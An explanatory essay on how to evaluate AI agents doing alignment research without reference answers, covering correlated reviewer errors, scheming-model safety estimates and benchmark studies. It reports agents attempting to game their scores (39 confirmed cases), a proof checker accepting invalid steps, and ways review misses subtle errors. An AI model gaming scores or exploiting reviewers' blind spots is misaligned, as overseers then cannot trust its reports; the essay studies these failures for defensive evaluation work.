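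Developers train agents to produce work that human reviewers approve, so the errors that survive training tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Suppose an agent's drafts contain 80 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 95%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. They catch 78 of the 100. If training removes exactly those 78, then 4 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones remain. The drafts have fewer errors, but the same reviewers would catch only about a quarter of those left, down from 78%.

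Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file `scheming_test.py`, which could reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

Finally, agents that run on the same model share its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data, so they are likely to make the same errors. This can make a safety assessment overconfident even if no single piece of research in it is wrong. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely for a safe model as for a scheming one. An assessor who starts from even odds and treats the papers as independent doubles the odds ten times. The result is 1,024 to 1 that the model is safe, or about a 0.1% chance of scheming. But suppose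 all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, and even after reading them there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the results show nothing. The chance of scheming is then

$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 5\%$$

which is about fifty times higher, although every paper may have reported its experiment accurately.

Bowkis and colleagues explain how review could fail, but they don't measure how often it does. Human researchers also share assumptions and write to please reviewers, and Bowkis and colleagues don't compare how often reviewers miss human errors with how often they miss agents' errors. The claim about correlated errors has the best experimental support.

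### Reviewers who miss the same errors

If three reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, all three miss only 0.2³ = 0.8% of them. If they all miss the same errors, the combined miss rate stays at 20%.

Real reviewers fall somewhere in between. For two of them, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of errors that each one misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss a share

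$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two reviewers who each miss 20% will both miss 4% if they are independent, and 12% if the correlation is 0.5.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation among nine models from seven model families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. On 1,000 questions, all nine models were wrong 51 times, whereas independent models would all have been wrong less than once. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The correction that reduced 72 clinical audits to 24 therefore reduces nine votes to

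$$\frac{9}{1 + (9-1) \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

Kohli chose questions that people often disagree on, so some of the "errors" may be defensible answers. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on a different task, in which it chose the better of two responses.

Evidence that using models from different developers reduces shared errors is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but so do models that are individually more accurate. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one way of reading the verdicts, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way, that share rose from 8.4%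 to 8.9%. A more accurate second reviewer may therefore help more than one from a different developer.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the answers. They gave the models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they certainly share an error. The method can't detect the error when both models accept only the false claim, because their answers are consistent. Training models to be consistent therefore makes this check less useful.

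### What agents can improve when there is a score

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, published by Anthropic in August 2026, tested agents on alignment research that benchmarks can measure. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, received the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks and tried again.

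The agents never saw the benchmark questions and couldn't train the small model on answers from a stronger one. Another copy of Claude read their code before each run to enforce the rules. On each benchmark, a method's score was the fraction it closed of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. These scores were averaged so that the overall score was zero if any benchmark showed no improvement.

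The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. They also improved results on a held-out benchmark for all ten behaviours and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods developed on one benchmark rather than several didn't generalise. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious transcripts and confirmed attempts to game the score in 39 of 1,601 (2.4%). None of the 39 produced a reported method.

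The comparison with people is less informative. Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

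Another check tested whether the training damaged the models' other abilities, but a model could pass with a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check therefore rules out a collapse in ability but not a substantial loss.

Another test was closer to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues discuss. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The score came from simulated conversations that other AI models conducted and graded, and Sonnet 5 had optimised its data for this kind of audit. In the main experiments, a Claude model both conducted and graded such audits, so any blind spot shared by Claude models could have affected both the research and its evaluation.

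The agents improved what the benchmarks measure, but people chose the benchmarks and decided that they were good measures of deception or flattery. That kind of judgement is hard to check, so these results don't contradict Bowkis and colleagues, whom Chen and colleagues cite when they explain the limits of their own study.

Even with a score, long runs are hard to judge because they produce so much. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave agents broad scientific topics and told them to keep making progress. Within weeks, the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers and eight experimental programmes. If each took three days to check, one person would need about 160 working days. Agents may also describe their work in shorthand that makes little sense outside the run. When a benchmark becomes too easy, they may devise harder tests and do better work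 than the score reflects. A researcher who searches the logs only for expected problems could miss that work.

### Five substitutes for a reference answer

Evaluators can still collect evidence about work that has no reference answer. Each method supports a different conclusion:

| Substitute | What a good result supports about unsolved problems | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Solved problem with the answer withheld | The agent can probably do work of similar kind and difficulty | Unsolved problems may need abilities that the solved ones didn't |
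| Delayed outcome | Early judgements are a useful guide in similar cases | The outcome may come too late to prevent harm |
| Replication by a different method | The result probably doesn't come from a mistake in one method | Both methods may share a false assumption |
| Division into checkable parts | The checked parts are right | The parts may not add up to the conclusion |
| Expert review with planted defects | Reviewers would catch a known share of similar errors | Real errors may be harder to find |

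### Withheld answers and delayed outcomes

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents had six days and \$3,000 worth of model use for each question, and the original authors graded the papers they produced. The agents did the engineering well, but the graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent tried a handful of ways to detect a change in the data, saw them fail and concluded that no such method would work. The author who graded its paper called this "a huge leap".

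The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted either paper and raised many of the same criticisms. But with no good paper in the test, an AI reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The authors also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are a very small sample, and developers have since released stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues, however, got similar failures when they repeated one experiment with another model and harness.

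A failure on solved problems is probably more informative than a success. An agent that can't answer a question people have already answered is unlikely to do better on a harder one of the same kind, while a success shows only that it can answer questions that turned out to have an answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a related test, using tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. Evaluators can then use the experts' verdicts to check whether a new review method helps non-experts reach the right conclusion.

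Delayed outcomes can correct an expert's first impression. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned research ideas from either human experts or a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas before and after they were carried out. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness, and on many measures the human ideas finished with higher scores. The final scores were still opinions, but reviewers now had results to base them on. An evaluator can use such cases to learn which early judgements to distrust, but can't wait for the outcome when it might be disastrous.

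### Replication and checkable parts

Replication is most convincing when the methods have little in common. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a Claude model's proof that more than 66% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a certain line. Earlier work had reached about 42%. An independent proof by a different method later gave the same bound as the model's, and two unrelated mistakes would be unlikely to produce the same number. Repeating the original method with the same model would be much weaker evidence, as the nine identical errors about doubled factory demand showed.

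Mathematicians can also use the proof assistant Lean to check every step of a proof by computer, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the researchers intended. In one case from kinetic theory, the study of how particles move and collide, Lean accepted a proof about a class of functions that contained only the zero function. The proof was correct but useless, as a human reviewer noticed. Reading a statement and its definitions is usually much quicker than checking the whole proof, so using Lean still saves a lot of work.

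The checker can also be wrong. Gusev and Bernal Neira ran agents that initially reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 optimisation problems. In a later audit, other agents found that the checker had accepted invalid steps. After the checker was repaired, 188 of the old results passed, and a new run certified 203. Nobody showed that any of the rejected bounds was false, but their certificates didn't prove them.

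Reviewers can check more of the work if they have the code and logs as well as the finished paper. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites Luo and colleagues' audit of AI-written research, in which accuracy at telling sound work from faulty work was 53.7% with the manuscript alone and 81.5% with the code and logs added. The set was evenly split between the two, so guessing would have scored about 50%.

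Correct parts don't guarantee a correct conclusion, as the example of the ten papers shows. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue and a person judges a disputed step. Debate suits conclusions that follow logically from their parts, but it offers no good way to combine uncertain evidence that rests on shared assumptions.

### Planted defects in research papers

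Researchers can test how much expert reviewers miss by planting defects in the work under review. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a trial of error detection and training with 607 reviewers at the medical journal *BMJ*. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that, across several controlled trials, reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted, and that training helped little.

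Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best of 11 AI systems caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. If the systems had missed errors independently, only about one error in 6,500 would have been missed by all 11. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and checked only some of the planted errors and verdicts by hand.

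An evaluator can use planted defects to estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70%, and also finds seven real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the paper originally had 7/0.7 = 10, so three are left. By the selection argument, this estimate is probably too low, because real errors in work that agents have optimised for approval are probably harder to find. If nobody ever finds a certain kind of error, the calculation can't estimate how common it is.

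### What companies do now

Companies mostly rely on people to evaluate their agents. In Pan and colleagues' survey of deployed agents, 74.2% of respondents used human reviewers, 51.6% used LLM judges and 42% used rules. Only 31 people answered this question, and they could choose more than one method. Of the 20 teams the researchers interviewed, 15 had no benchmark and relied on methods such as user feedback and live comparisons between versions.

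Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge also used human reviewers. The judge gave each result a confidence rating, and experts checked the results with low ratings along with a random sample of the rest. The random sample is essential for finding plausible errors, because a judge may give them high ratings. Gusev and Bernal Neira similarly recommend that, in research, experts check a random sample of the claims that AI reviewers have accepted, and repeat the check whenever the models change.

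Experts who review a random sample find only the errors they recognise. One interviewed team, which built an agent that helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatment, learned about some mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. A team like this could find out which errors its experts miss by comparing their original verdicts with those outcomes.
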